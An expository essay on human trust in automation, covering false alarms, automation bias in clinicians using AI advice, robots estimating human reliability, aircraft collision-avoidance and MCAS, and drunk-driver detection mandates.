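Whether the operator should ignore a particular alarm depends on how much would be lost by responding. If each response loses *C* and a response to a true alarm prevents a loss of *L*, responding is worthwhile on average only when *L* is more than about six times *C* (590 divided by 95). Stopping the line for an hour to save a batch worth four hours of production would therefore lose production on average, but glancing at the flow meter for ten seconds would be well worthwhile. A low share of true alarms can justify refusing to stop the line on an alarm alone, but it rarely justifies skipping a quick check.

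If this alarm caught every problem, the share of its alarms that are true would rise only from 16% to 17%. If its false-alarm rate fell from 5% to 1%, the share would rise to 49%. But when engineers make an alarm less sensitive to avoid false alarms, it usually misses more real problems.

### Conflict alerts in air traffic control

Air traffic controllers work every day with conflict alerts, which warn that two aircraft may soon come too close together. Many of these alerts are unnecessary. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts in American en route centres were nuisances. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) describes an extreme case in West African upper airspace, where one system produced 315 alerts in 11 months and experts judged all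 but two to be false.

*Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) found that controllers at facilities with higher rates of false alerts did not fail to respond to true alerts more often, respond to them more slowly or let aircraft come too close more often. The study used radar data on 497 alerts at five facilities, and 47% of the alerts were false. If people learn to ignore an alarm that keeps "crying wolf", controllers who saw more false alerts should have missed more true ones or responded to them later.

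This is reassuring, although it does not show that false alarms are harmless. Controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded because they had already seen the conflict on the radar display, so their response to an alert is weak evidence of how much they depended on it. In the laboratory, by contrast, the alarm was often people's first sign of trouble. Five facilities are also very few for this comparison, since they may differ in traffic, staffing and training as well as in false alerts.

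The predictive-value calculation suggests another reason. When 53% of alerts are true and the danger is a collision, a controller has good reason to look. A quick look would still be worthwhile if only two alerts in 315 were true, but a controller might go months without seeing a true one. We therefore can't infer from the result at the five facilities whether controllers would stay alert under the West African system.

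Friedman-Berg and colleagues estimated nuisance rates partly from how long alerts lasted and from whether and when controllers responded. That is a reasonable way to count alerts that needed no action, but it could misclassify an alert as a nuisance if a controller wrongly ignored it. To detect a cry-wolf effect, researchers need to determine which alerts were true without relying on what the controller did.

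### Do people punish machines more than people?

Some researchers think that people forgive a machine's errors less readily than a colleague's because they expect automation to be nearly perfect, so its errors surprise them more. Researchers call this expectation the perfect automation schema. Other researchers think that people apply the same social rules to machines as to each other, and would therefore react similarly to a machine's errors and a colleague's.

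*Automation Biases in Human-Robot Trust Interactions* (Alarcon, 2021) summarises research at the US Air Force Research Laboratory that partly supports the idea that people judge machines more harshly than humans. After a partner let them down, participants lowered their ratings of trustworthiness more for a robot than for a human, but only when they could attribute the failure to something specific about the partner. Poor performance had much stronger effects than selfishness or broken promises.

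Alarcon, Hamdan and colleagues, in *Trust Violations in Human-Human and Human-Robot Interactions*, found no such difference. Their 44 participants lent money to a partner, who ran through a virtual maze collecting boxes and then chose how much to pay back. The partner was either a person or a small humanoid robot, and the researchers had recorded the partner's moves in advance. In the third and fourth of five rounds, some partners ran into buildings, some returned less than they had promised and some collected boxes that only they could profit from. Participants got the same amount back in every case. The type of partner made no difference to how much any of these violations reduced trust, and over time participants lent more to the robot than to the person. But each of the six combinations of partner and violation had only about seven participants, so the experiment could easily have missed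 a real difference.

*The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, by Rieger, Kugler and colleagues, casts doubt on the idea that people expect automation to be perfect. In an online experiment, participants did a simulated medical X-ray task with advice they were told came from an AI, a human expert or a human novice. They trusted the expert most, the AI less and the novice least. Trust fell when the advice became imperfect, but participants forgave all three advisers to a similar degree.

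These results suggest that people's reactions to a machine's errors depend on which human it replaces. People may expect more of a machine than of a beginner and less of it than of an expert. The loss of trust also depends on how much trust there was before the error. If an operator trusts a controller at 90 and a colleague at 70, and one error by each reduces her trust in them by a tenth, the controller loses 9 points and the colleague 7, even though she treated both errors the same way. To show that people hold machines to a harsher standard, researchers would have to compare partners whom participants trusted equally before the error. Until they do so with larger samples, the general claim remains doubtful. It seems most likely to hold for performance failures.

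### Restoring trust after an error

Good performance is the best-supported way to restore trust. In the X-ray experiment, participants' attitudes and behaviour both recovered once the advice was perfect again, whichever adviser they believed they had. The adjustments in Yang and colleagues' table imply that it takes about two to four correct recommendations to make up for a wrong one.

That may be too optimistic for a controller. Participants in both experiments could notice when the adviser improved because they kept seeing its recommendations, even when they rejected them. But an operator who has switched the pump to manual can't notice whether its automatic control has improved.

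An apology is a quicker way to try to restore trust, and researchers have tested it with robots. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025) had 30 people work with a four-legged robot on two tasks modelled on construction work. The robot fetched foam bricks for a small wall and went to a storage area to count the remaining bricks. After a success, it showed a glad face and confirmed the result. After a failure, it showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. Trust fell sharply after failures, then recovered by 44% in the fetching task and 38% in the counting task.

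Naderi and colleagues credit the apology for this recovery. But because the robot apologised for its failures, these figures do not show how much trust would have returned without an apology. The recovery came mostly from ratings of how the robot interacted and communicated, while ratings of its competence only partly recovered. This pattern is desirable, because apologising for miscounting bricks does not make the robot better at counting them.

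Regaining trust isn't always desirable. If the robot still miscounts bricks as often, a successful apology makes its users' trust less accurate. A good explanation avoids this problem because it gives people information about the next failure. An operator who learns that the controller failed because thick milk had fouled the flow sensor can keep trusting it with thin milk and watch it closely when the feed is thick. Naderi and colleagues cite earlier research in which explanations, promises and even denials often helped to repair trust. But a false, soothing explanation could also raise trust, so to show that an explanation worked, researchers also need to test whether people then rely on the machine at the right times.

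### What a long run without errors shows

The Royal Majesty drifted off course for 24 hours, which shows that a failure may give little warning. A navigation system can keep displaying a plausible but wrong position, whereas operators notice a surging pump or a false alarm.

A long record of good performance is weaker evidence than it seems. If a controller spoils each batch with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of *n* good batches in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A controller that spoils a quarter of its batches will produce ten good ones in a row about 6% of the time. A hundred good batches in a row rule out failure rates above roughly 3%, at 95% confidence. That might satisfy a dairy, but a ship's captain would need much stronger evidence. In both cases, the record is also weak evidence of how the system will perform in conditions it has not yet met.

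The automation may also have made more errors than the operator knows about. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, participants learned after every trial whether they had been right. At work, people often discover an error only if they look for it. Suppose the controller underheats one batch in 100, and only testing the milk reveals this. An operator who tests one batch in 20 will discover, on average, one underheated batch for every 2,000 produced. She may decide that the controller hardly ever fails and test even less often, which will make it seem even more reliable.

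The effect of high trust on how much people check automation seems to depend on the job. Muir and Moray's operators checked less when their trust was high, but Balfe and colleagues detected no such drop among signallers.

### Clinicians with wrong advice

Much of the recent evidence on how people respond to bad advice from AI comes from medicine, where researchers often speak of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. Complacency differs from automation bias in that it concerns how often a person checks rather than what she decides. A doctor who barely looks at a scan because an AI has already rated it shows both.

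*Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a study in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% for inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% for very experienced ones.

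These effects are very large, and newer randomised trials have found smaller ones. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan, who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six fictional patients and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations, which about 70% did, according to a summary by NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations. That group averaged 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for physicians who received unaltered advice.

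The researchers wrote the errors themselves, so the result doesn't depend on how good that version of ChatGPT was. Wrong advice still affected the physicians' diagnoses after training, but the trial can't show whether the training helped, because every physician received it. The trial also had no group without AI, so it doesn't show that the physicians would have done better on their own. It shows that wrong advice leads to worse diagnoses than right advice, which would be true even if the physicians had used the advice sensibly.

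Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, measured clinicians' performance both with and without AI. They asked 259 clinicians to treat patients with breathing failure, which can have up to three causes at once. For the conditions on which the AI was mostly wrong, 62% of treatment decisions were correct without AI and 50% were correct when clinicians saw its predictions. But the cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or impatience could account for some of the fall.

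The researchers also randomly assigned some clinicians to a version that withheld these doubtful predictions and displayed a message that the model was deferring to them. This restored part of the lost accuracy, but clinicians then left more conditions untreated than they had without any AI. They had ticked a box confirming that a missing prediction did not mean the patient was free of the condition, but some may still have read it that way, much as operators assume nothing is wrong when an alarm stays silent.

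### Following wrong advice and being misled by it

A doctor who agrees with a wrong recommendation might have made the same mistake without it. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised crossover trial in which pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with AI help. The AI was wrong in 120 of these, and the pathologists' final diagnosis matched its error in 93 (78%). In 81 of those 93, the pathologist's diagnosis without AI was also wrong, so the 78% figure alone would overstate automation bias. Only 12 diagnoses changed from right to wrong in agreement with the AI, while 477 of the 5,264 changed from wrong to right.

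The 12 cases still matter. The pathologists' final diagnosis was right in 26 of the 120 cases, so at most 39 of their unaided diagnoses can have been right. The wrong AI prediction was therefore associated with the loss of at least 12 out of 39 correct diagnoses, or about three in ten. Harm was rare mostly because the AI was rarely wrong, but the risk was considerable when it was wrong and the pathologist had been right.

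*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* reports a similar balance. After seeing AI recommendations, clinicians corrected 384 wrong diagnoses and changed 46 correct ones to wrong ones. A hospital would reasonably accept that exchange, and a study that counted only the 46 new errors would make the system look worse than it is.

Doctors can also improve on bad advice. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) studied a system that recommends fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the records of 6,928 patients, its recommendations were associated with better outcomes overall than the treatments doctors had chosen, but this advantage disappeared in some kinds of complex case. A doctor who based her trust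 on the system's average performance would therefore trust it too much in some of the cases where she most wanted help.

The researchers then gave 228 critical care physicians up to six complex cases each, and five sepsis experts rated every possible treatment. Physicians who saw a single recommended treatment made an optimal choice 56% of the time. If they had always followed the recommendation, they would have made an optimal choice only 32% of the time. Unaided physicians did so 47% of the time, which was not statistically significantly different from 56%.

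Physicians did well with this advice partly because they adjusted it. When the recommendation was poor, they often picked a treatment one step away from it, with slightly more or less of the fluid or drug. These choices were much more likely to be optimal than choices further away. Several physicians said the advice had made them think harder, and one felt "like someone else was watching over me judging my decision".

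Even so, the advice moved some physicians towards bad treatments. Physicians who saw the advice chose exactly the recommended treatment 27% of the time, compared with 8% for unaided physicians, and the effect was not detectably weaker when the recommendation was poor. Sivaraman and colleagues thus found both over-reliance and useful correction in the same group of doctors.

### How often should an operator check?

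Calling an operator complacent implies that she checked too rarely, which requires a standard for how often she should have checked. Without that standard, the explanation is circular, because the missed fault is both what her complacency is supposed to explain and the evidence for it. Even an operator who checks at the best possible rate will miss some faults for a while. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) write more carefully of operators' "apparent over-reliance" in *Why are people’s decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*.

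A simple model gives such a standard. Suppose each check costs *c*, hidden faults begin at a rate of λ per hour, and a fault costs *h* per hour until the next check reveals it. If the operator checks every *T* hours, a fault lasts *T*/2 hours on average before she finds it. When faults are rare, her cost per hour is then about:

*c*/*T* + λ*hT*/2

The total hourly cost is lowest when *T* = √(2*c*/λ*h*). If a check costs £2 (*c*), a fault begins every 400 hours on average (λ = 1/400) and a hidden fault costs £100 an hour (*h*), the operator should check every four hours (*T*), at a total cost of £1 an hour. Checking every hour would cost £2.13 an hour, and checking every 12 hours would cost £1.67. An operator on the four-hour schedule who finds a fault that has been hidden for three and a half hours has been unlucky rather than complacent.

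The model also shows why an operator is right to check less often after a real improvement in reliability. If the controller becomes a hundred times more reliable, the best interval between checks becomes ten times longer. If a hidden fault becomes a hundred times more harmful, she should check ten times as often.

The radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study may have had better reason to follow the suggestions than their results imply. Someone who has seen ten correct suggestions out of ten, and knows nothing else about the system, could reasonably estimate a 92% chance that the next one is right (11/12, by Laplace's rule of succession). The radiologists' own accuracy was about 80%, so some deference was reasonable after such a start, even though only 70% of the later suggestions were right. But they could also see the mammograms, and the very experienced readers' better results suggest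 that the images often held enough information to reject a wrong suggestion.

In defence of the concept, people can often tell that a crew checks too little without knowing exactly how much checking is best. A crew that compared its position with an independent source every four hours would have had about six chances to notice the Royal Majesty's drift. On any plausible estimate of the effort of checking and the harm from an accident, one check in 24 hours is too few for a ship full of passengers. The source has to be independent because a display fed by the faulty system may not reveal the error, however often the crew looks at it.

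Experiments can avoid the circular argument by recording people's checks, with eye tracking or a log of which readings each person opened. Researchers can then hold constant the error rate, the stakes, and the time and effort a check takes, and change only something that should not affect how often people check, such as whether the machine's errors come early or late. If one group checks much less than the other, at least one of them is checking at the wrong rate. Before calling the group that checked less complacent, researchers would still need to estimate the burden of checking and the harm from missed errors, and show that this group checked too little.

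## What happens when a machine judges its operator unreliable?

A machine that rates its operator as unreliable may only flash a warning, or it may lock the operator out of the controls. Stronger responses can prevent more harm, but they also do more harm when the rating is wrong.

### From a warning to a lockout

| Response | Example | Cost if the person was fit to act |
|---|---|---|
| Warn | A car chimes when the driver's eyelids droop | Annoyance, and less attention to later warnings |
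| Ask for confirmation | A pump controller asks the operator to confirm an unusually high speed | A few seconds, which may matter in an emergency |
| Restrict | The controller accepts only a narrow range of speeds | The operator cannot make an unusual but correct move |
| Take over | An aircraft pulls up on its own | The pilot loses control at a critical moment |
| Lock out | A car will not start | The driver cannot leave |

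A warning or a request for confirmation leaves control authority with the person, so it helps only if that person can respond sensibly. For example, a request for confirmation does not help when a driver is asleep, or is drunk and may agree to whatever the machine proposes.

A machine can also take control without assessing the operator, for example when an aircraft is about to hit the ground. Most protective systems in aircraft work this way, whereas driver-monitoring systems assess the driver directly.

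### Computing trust in a person

*Computational models of artificial and natural trust in robotics* (Vinanzi, Romeo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 101 papers on robots that estimate how far they can rely on others or how far others trust them. In one example, a robot helps someone set a table. If the person often drops dishes, the robot might offer to carry the plates and suggest that the person fetch the cutlery.

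To make such a choice, the robot needs an estimate of the person and a rule for acting on it. Ali, Azevedo-Sa and colleagues (2022), in *Heterogeneous human–robot task allocation based on artificial trust*, proposed a rule that gives each task to whichever partner offers the higher expected reward. Three of them had published a two-way trust model with another colleague in 2021, in which the same basic equations can describe a person's trust in a robot or a robot's artificial trust in a person.

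In this model, artificial trust is the estimated probability that the person will succeed at a task. Each task requires certain capabilities, each at a certain level on a scale from 0 to 1. The person's levels are unknown, so the robot keeps a range for each capability and treats every value in it as equally likely. Each range starts as the full scale. A success raises the bottom of the range to the level that the task required, and a failure lowers the top. If a result contradicts the range, such as a failure at a task that looked easy for the person, the range widens instead.

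Suppose a maintenance robot works with the operator of the pasteurisation plant and tracks two of her capabilities.

| | Diagnosing faults | Precise handwork |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| After she succeeds at a task that requires 0.6 and 0.3 | 0.6 to 1 | 0.3 to 1 |
| After she fails at a task that requires 0.5 and 0.8 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.3 to 0.8 |

The next task requires 0.7 in diagnosis and 0.4 in handwork. For each capability, trust is the share of the range that lies above the requirement:

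trust = (top − requirement) / (top − bottom)

This gives 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 for diagnosis and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for handwork. The model treats the two as independent and multiplies them, so the robot's trust in her for this task is 0.48.

A low score alone doesn't determine who should do a task. Suppose the operator's chance of success is 0.48 and the robot's is 0.7, success is worth 10 points, and the job uses 1 point of the operator's time or 4 points of the robot's. In a simple version of the reward rule, the operator's expected reward is 0.48 × 10 − 1 = 3.8 and the robot's is 0.7 × 10 − 4 = 3.0, so the operator gets the task even though the robot is more likely to succeed. If success were worth 20 points, the robot would get the task, because its expected reward would be 10.0 and the operator's 8.6.

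The example also shows a flaw in the model. Before the failure, the robot's trust in her for this task would have been 0.64. The failed task required a lot of handwork and little diagnosis, so poor handwork probably caused the failure, but the model lowered its estimates of both skills. If it had lowered only the handwork estimate, her score would be 0.60 rather than 0.48.

The researchers tested the model's predictions of people's trust in a machine on data from 284 people, who watched videos of a simulated self-driving car and rated their trust in it to do a different task. The model predicted these ratings with an average error of 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.22 for the better of two rival models. The researchers tested artificial trust, the machine's trust in a person, only in a simulation, on an imaginary partner whose capabilities never changed, although real operators'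 capabilities change as they learn or get tired and vary from day to day.

A person may also be able to do a task but not want to, so Centeio Jorge, de Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Trust in Mutually Adaptive Human-Machine Teams*, consider willingness as well as competence. They suggest that a machine with low trust in someone might offer help or propose a different division of work. They note that designers still have to choose the threshold at which a person should not do a task, and decide whether to aim for performance, low risk or the person's satisfaction. They also say that nobody can check the machine's estimate against a person's true trustworthiness, so researchers have to judge it by its effects on the team.

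Those effects can be misleading. A robot that stops giving someone the plates gets no more evidence about whether she drops them. Team performance may look fine while the robot's estimate of her reliability stays wrong for months. Occasional low-stakes trials would help, as would letting her dispute her score. Centeio Jorge and colleagues likewise argue that people should be able to intervene when they disagree with the machine's assessment.

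### Automatic ground collision avoidance

Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they have lost their sense of direction or fainted during a hard turn. When the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) detects an imminent collision, it takes the controls, rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity, and then returns control to the pilot. The Air Force added it to its F-16 fleet in September 2014, according to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems*.

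Earlier systems only warned the pilot. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) explains that an unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning, a disoriented one may respond wrongly, and frequent false alarms undermine trust.

The designers of Auto-GCAS ranked three principles for the system: first do no harm to the pilot or aircraft, then do not impede the mission, and then avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions is the system's purpose, but it ranks last because pilots can switch Auto-GCAS off, and it cannot save them when it is off.

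The developers had pilots fly towards terrain under various conditions and pull up when they reached their own comfort limit, to find out when a takeover would annoy them. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. The developers measured the limit as time to impact, whereas previous efforts had used height above the ground. Their "nuisance budget" is the time between the moment a takeover stops being a nuisance and the last moment the aircraft can still clear the ground. If pilots would accept a takeover from 1.5 seconds before that last moment, for example, the system has 1.5 seconds to act.

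This design also largely solves the problem of judging the pilot. Auto-GCAS waits until a pilot who knew where the ground was would almost certainly have pulled up already, so the flight path is strong evidence that he needs help, even though the system does not measure whether he is conscious. Waiting leaves the aircraft little room for error. Lyons and colleagues report that the designers aimed to prevent up to 98% of the kinds of crash that had happened in the past.

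Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots, whose trust in the system depended most on its ability to avoid false alarms. Its reliability in flight tests also mattered, as did its use of a manoeuvre that matches what pilots learn in training. The pilots liked two arrows on the head-up display that move together as a takeover approaches. But Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots could use the arrows to fly closer to the ground than before, and might fly more aggressively if they expect the system always to save them.

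These test pilots had extensive experience with Auto-GCAS, so their views may not represent those of ordinary squadrons. In *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) interviewed operational F-16 pilots during the first year of the study and found that the system was generally well received and trusted. *Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors* (2019) analysed a survey of 142 operational F-16 pilots. Those who found the system more useful also reported using it more. Neither the interviews nor the survey can show whether trust led pilots to take more risks. That would require comparing how low and how hard pilots flew before and after they got the system.

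### Limits that a pilot can and cannot override

Many airliners have envelope protection, which keeps the aircraft within safe limits of speed, angle and load. It works continuously, so it restricts the pilot's commands rather than taking over.

Airbus uses hard limits. When an A320's flight computers are working normally, they will not bank the aircraft beyond 67 degrees or exceed about 2.5 g, however far the pilot moves the stick. Boeing chose soft limits for the 777. If the pilot banks beyond 35 degrees, the control wheel pushes back, but a pilot who turns it hard enough can bank further.

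Hard limits let a frightened pilot demand maximum performance from the aircraft without working out how much is safe. When a US Airways A320 lost both engines in 2009, the captain could pull the stick fully back just before landing on the Hudson River without risking a stall, as the US National Transportation Safety Board noted.

Defenders of soft limits reply that a pilot may need to overstress the aircraft to save it. They often cite a China Airlines Boeing 747 that fell about 30,000 feet in 1985. Its crew recovered at around 5 g, which badly damaged the aircraft, but everyone survived. However, good envelope protection might have prevented the fall, which weakens the example.

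A better argument for soft limits is that the computers may be wrong about the aircraft. In 2008, a faulty unit on a Qantas A330 sent false readings of the angle at which the wings met the air. The flight computers twice pushed the nose down sharply, although nothing was wrong with the aircraft's attitude, and more than 100 people were injured. In 2014, two sensors froze on a Lufthansa A321, and its protection system began a descent the pilots had not commanded. European regulators then told A320-family crews facing this problem to switch off two of the three units that supply the computers with air data, which removes the hard limits.

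Pilots can override even a hard limit, but only if they know about the override switches and have time to use them. They can override a soft limit by instinct, which helps when the computer is wrong but is dangerous if the pilot is mistaken.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, the pilots and the automation competed for control, but the automation was not judging the pilots. Boeing had added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make the aircraft handle like earlier 737s. In manual flight with the flaps up, MCAS read the angle between the wings and the oncoming air from a single sensor. If the angle was too high, MCAS tilted the horizontal surface on the tail to push the nose down.

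On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high. According to the final report of Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (2019), MCAS then pushed the nose down for up to ten seconds at a time. The captain raised it again with the switches on his control wheel, but MCAS could start again five seconds after he released them. This happened more than 20 times. The captain then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too short, and the aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

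On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column stopped the tail surface from moving against the pilot. Boeing disabled this feature while MCAS was active, and the pilots' manuals did not explain MCAS. The crew could still have cut power to the motor that moves the tail surface, using two switches between the seats. A different crew had done so the day before, on the same aircraft with the same fault, and landed safely.

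In March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 used the switches to cut the power, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the backup wheel by hand. They apparently switched the power back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died. In their final report (2022), Ethiopian investigators blamed MCAS. US and French investigators agreed that MCAS was central, but said the report gave too little attention to the crew's performance.

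Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct an unwanted MCAS movement. The National Transportation Safety Board (2019) found that the company's simulator tests of this assumption had left out the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off. The engineers had in effect built a generous estimate of the crew's response into the design, and the system could not revise it using evidence from the flight.

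The redesigned MCAS compares two angle-of-attack sensors and acts only once each time the angle gets too high. It can never move the tail surface further than the pilots can counter by pulling on the column, so they can overcome it without finding a switch.

### Drowsy, distracted and drunk drivers

Driver-monitoring systems assess the driver directly. Some track the driver's eyes, face and head with a camera, while others estimate the driver's state from steering.

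The European Union requires such monitors but limits them to warnings. Under its 2019 General Safety Regulation, all new cars have had to warn drowsy drivers since July 2024, and distraction warnings were due to extend to all new cars in July 2026. The rules require a distraction warning when the driver looks down for more than 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or faster, or for more than six seconds at lower speeds. At 50 km/h, a car covers about 49 metres in 3.5 seconds. Carmakers must also make it possible to fit an alcohol interlock, which prevents the car from starting until the driver passes a breath test, but they do not have to install one.

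The United States has chosen a stronger response to drunk driving but has not yet put it into effect. In 2021, Congress told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to require technology in new cars that detects impairment without any action by the driver and then prevents or limits driving. The rule was due in November 2024, with a possible extension of up to three years. NHTSA requested public comments in *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2024), which covered alcohol, drowsiness and distraction but left out drugs because the detection technology was too immature. According to *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (Fix, 2026), a column in a conservative outlet, the agency had not formally proposed a rule as of 24 October 2026.

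The law has survived so far. In January 2026, the House of Representatives voted 268 to 164 against removing its funding, as The Independent's *Federal law would stop the cars of drunk or impaired drivers* reports. That spring, Representative Chip Roy called the requirement a threat to privacy and proposed an amendment to repeal it, according to Dallas Observer's *Plano US Rep Targets Anti-Drunk Driving 'Kill Switch' Tech*.

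Supporters and regulators disagree about whether technology to detect drunk drivers is ready. Mothers Against Drunk Driving claims in its *HALT Fact Sheet* (2026) that the technology already exists. The regulator NHTSA, in its report to Congress, *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), describes breath sensors, touch sensors that shine light into the skin, and cameras that look for signs of drunkenness. But it found no product on sale that detects alcohol impairment both passively and accurately, and no car in production that can passively measure whether a driver is at or above the legal limit. Both sides may be partly right, since the technology exists as prototypes, but a mandate needs a proven product.

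The right response also depends on when the car detects the problem. NHTSA thinks preventing a parked car from moving would probably work, but stopping a moving car in its lane could itself cause serious harm.

### What false positives cost

As with alarms for rare faults, even an accurate detector will mostly stop unimpaired drivers if impairment is rare enough. NHTSA cites estimates of 227 billion driving trips a year in the United States and 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving in 2020, or roughly one trip in 1,800. The table assumes that the detector catches 99.9% of impaired drivers and varies how often it wrongly flags sober drivers.

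| Sober trips wrongly flagged | Sober trips stopped per year | Share of stops that catch an impaired driver |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.3 billion | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 227 million | 36% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 23 million | 85% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.3 million | 98% |

NHTSA writes that 99.9% accuracy could produce "millions to tens of millions" of errors a year. Multiplying its own figures gives about 227 million, and the agency doesn't explain the difference. The carmakers' trade association told regulators that one false positive in 10,000 trips could affect thousands of sober drivers a day. That also seems to be an underestimate, because NHTSA's trip figure gives about 62,000 a day.

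Despite these numbers, such a system could be worth using, because drunk driving is also very costly. It was involved in 12,429 deaths in 2023, and NHTSA puts the societal cost of the deaths alcohol caused at about $165 billion. Suppose a system prevented nearly all of those deaths but stopped 227 million sober trips. It would break even if each false stop did about $730 worth of harm, before counting the price of the equipment or the injuries it prevented. A driver who waits ten minutes and tries again loses far less than that.

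Real systems would do worse than this, because some drunk drivers would get around them. An average also doesn't show whether errors affect some drivers much more than others. If a camera mistakes a medical condition for drunkenness, it may stop the same person from starting her car every morning. Keith Self, another member of Congress, asked people to imagine a woman trying to flee an attacker in a car that won't start. One failure like that could do more harm than thousands of short delays.

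A second test could remove many errors. If two tests each wrongly flagged one sober driver in 1,000, and their errors were independent, both would flag only one sober driver in a million. In practice their errors may share a cause, because two breath sensors could both react to a drunk passenger. Pairing a breath sensor with a camera would therefore work better. NHTSA adds that error rates are unacceptably high for drivers near the legal limit, where a tiny difference in alcohol level determines whether driving is legal.

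### Who should have the final say?

Supporters of machine override can point to people who are unfit to use their authority. An unconscious pilot does not benefit from the right to decide when to pull up. A drunk driver can still decide, but alcohol has impaired her judgement, and the people she might kill have no say. The US law is named after the Abbas family, five of whom died in 2019 when a driver with almost four times the legal blood alcohol limit hit their car.

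Supporters of final human authority argue that a machine responds only to what its sensors detect and its designers foresaw. Representative Thomas Massie, who led the attempt to remove the law's funding, gave the example of a mother who swerves in a snowstorm to avoid a neighbour's pet, and whose car then classifies her as impaired and shuts down. Better sensors might prevent that error, but the woman fleeing an attacker is a harder case. She may really be drunk, and driving may still be the safest thing she can do, so even a perfect detector would not settle whether the car should stop her. It also seems unfair to hold people responsible for an outcome that a machine has prevented them from changing.

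The two sides sometimes misunderstand each other because a person can exercise authority in advance. An F-16 pilot who leaves Auto-GCAS on has agreed, while he can think clearly, that it may take control of the aircraft for a few seconds. He gives up authority when he is least able to use it and gets it back straight afterwards. This seems the best arrangement where possible, provided the system rarely acts without good reason. Pilots had not consented to MCAS, because they had not been told about it, and it acted repeatedly on data from one sensor.

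Advance consent works less well for drunk driving, because drunk drivers could turn the system off if the car had an off switch, and removing the switch would leave sober owners no choice. Courts already require some convicted drivers to use interlocks, which NHTSA says are effective. This limits the burden to people whose convictions justify it, but doesn't stop drunk drivers who have never been convicted.

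The US law allows cars to limit driving rather than prevent it, so regulators could permit an emergency override that lets a flagged driver travel slowly for a short distance. A sober driver flagged by mistake would then rarely be left in danger, and regulators could accept a less accurate detector than they would need for a complete lockout. But some drunk drivers would abuse the override, and even a slow car can kill a pedestrian. Whether the override is worthwhile depends on how often drunk drivers would use it, which regulators could measure in a trial before requiring it in every new car.

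## Does suspicion in either direction reduce cooperation?

Suspicion in either direction may reduce cooperation, which *Human-Agent Cooperation to Support Resilience* (Chiou, 2016) roughly defines as acting for a group's benefit at some personal sacrifice. A driver whose car has wrongly flagged her as drunk may tape over its camera. An operator who thinks somebody has tampered with a machine may stop answering its requests for help.

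It is hard to show that suspicion reduces cooperation. Suspicion involves perceived malicious intent, but people have many other reasons not to cooperate, such as thinking a machine is incompetent, not caring what happens to it, or resenting the loss of control. Most of the relevant experiments changed something close to suspicion, such as a partner's label or generosity, rather than suspicion itself.

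### Partners labelled as bots

Researchers often study cooperation with a game called the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. If the same pair plays many rounds, each player can reward or punish the other's earlier choices.

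In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019), Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues had 698 online workers play at least 50 rounds with either a person or a bot. They told about half the truth about their partner and lied to the rest, so some people played with a bot they believed was human and others with a human they believed was a bot. This design separates the effect of what participants were told from the effect of how their partner played.

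The bot used a learning algorithm that rewards cooperation, forgives occasional lapses and punishes prolonged defection. Participants cooperated in 46% of their choices with bots and 41% with humans. The gap arose mainly because cooperation between humans declined during the game, while the bot kept it steady. But people cooperated about ten percentage points less when they believed their partner was a bot, which cancelled out the bot's advantage. The researchers told another 190 participants that people do better if they treat the bot as human, and this made essentially no difference.

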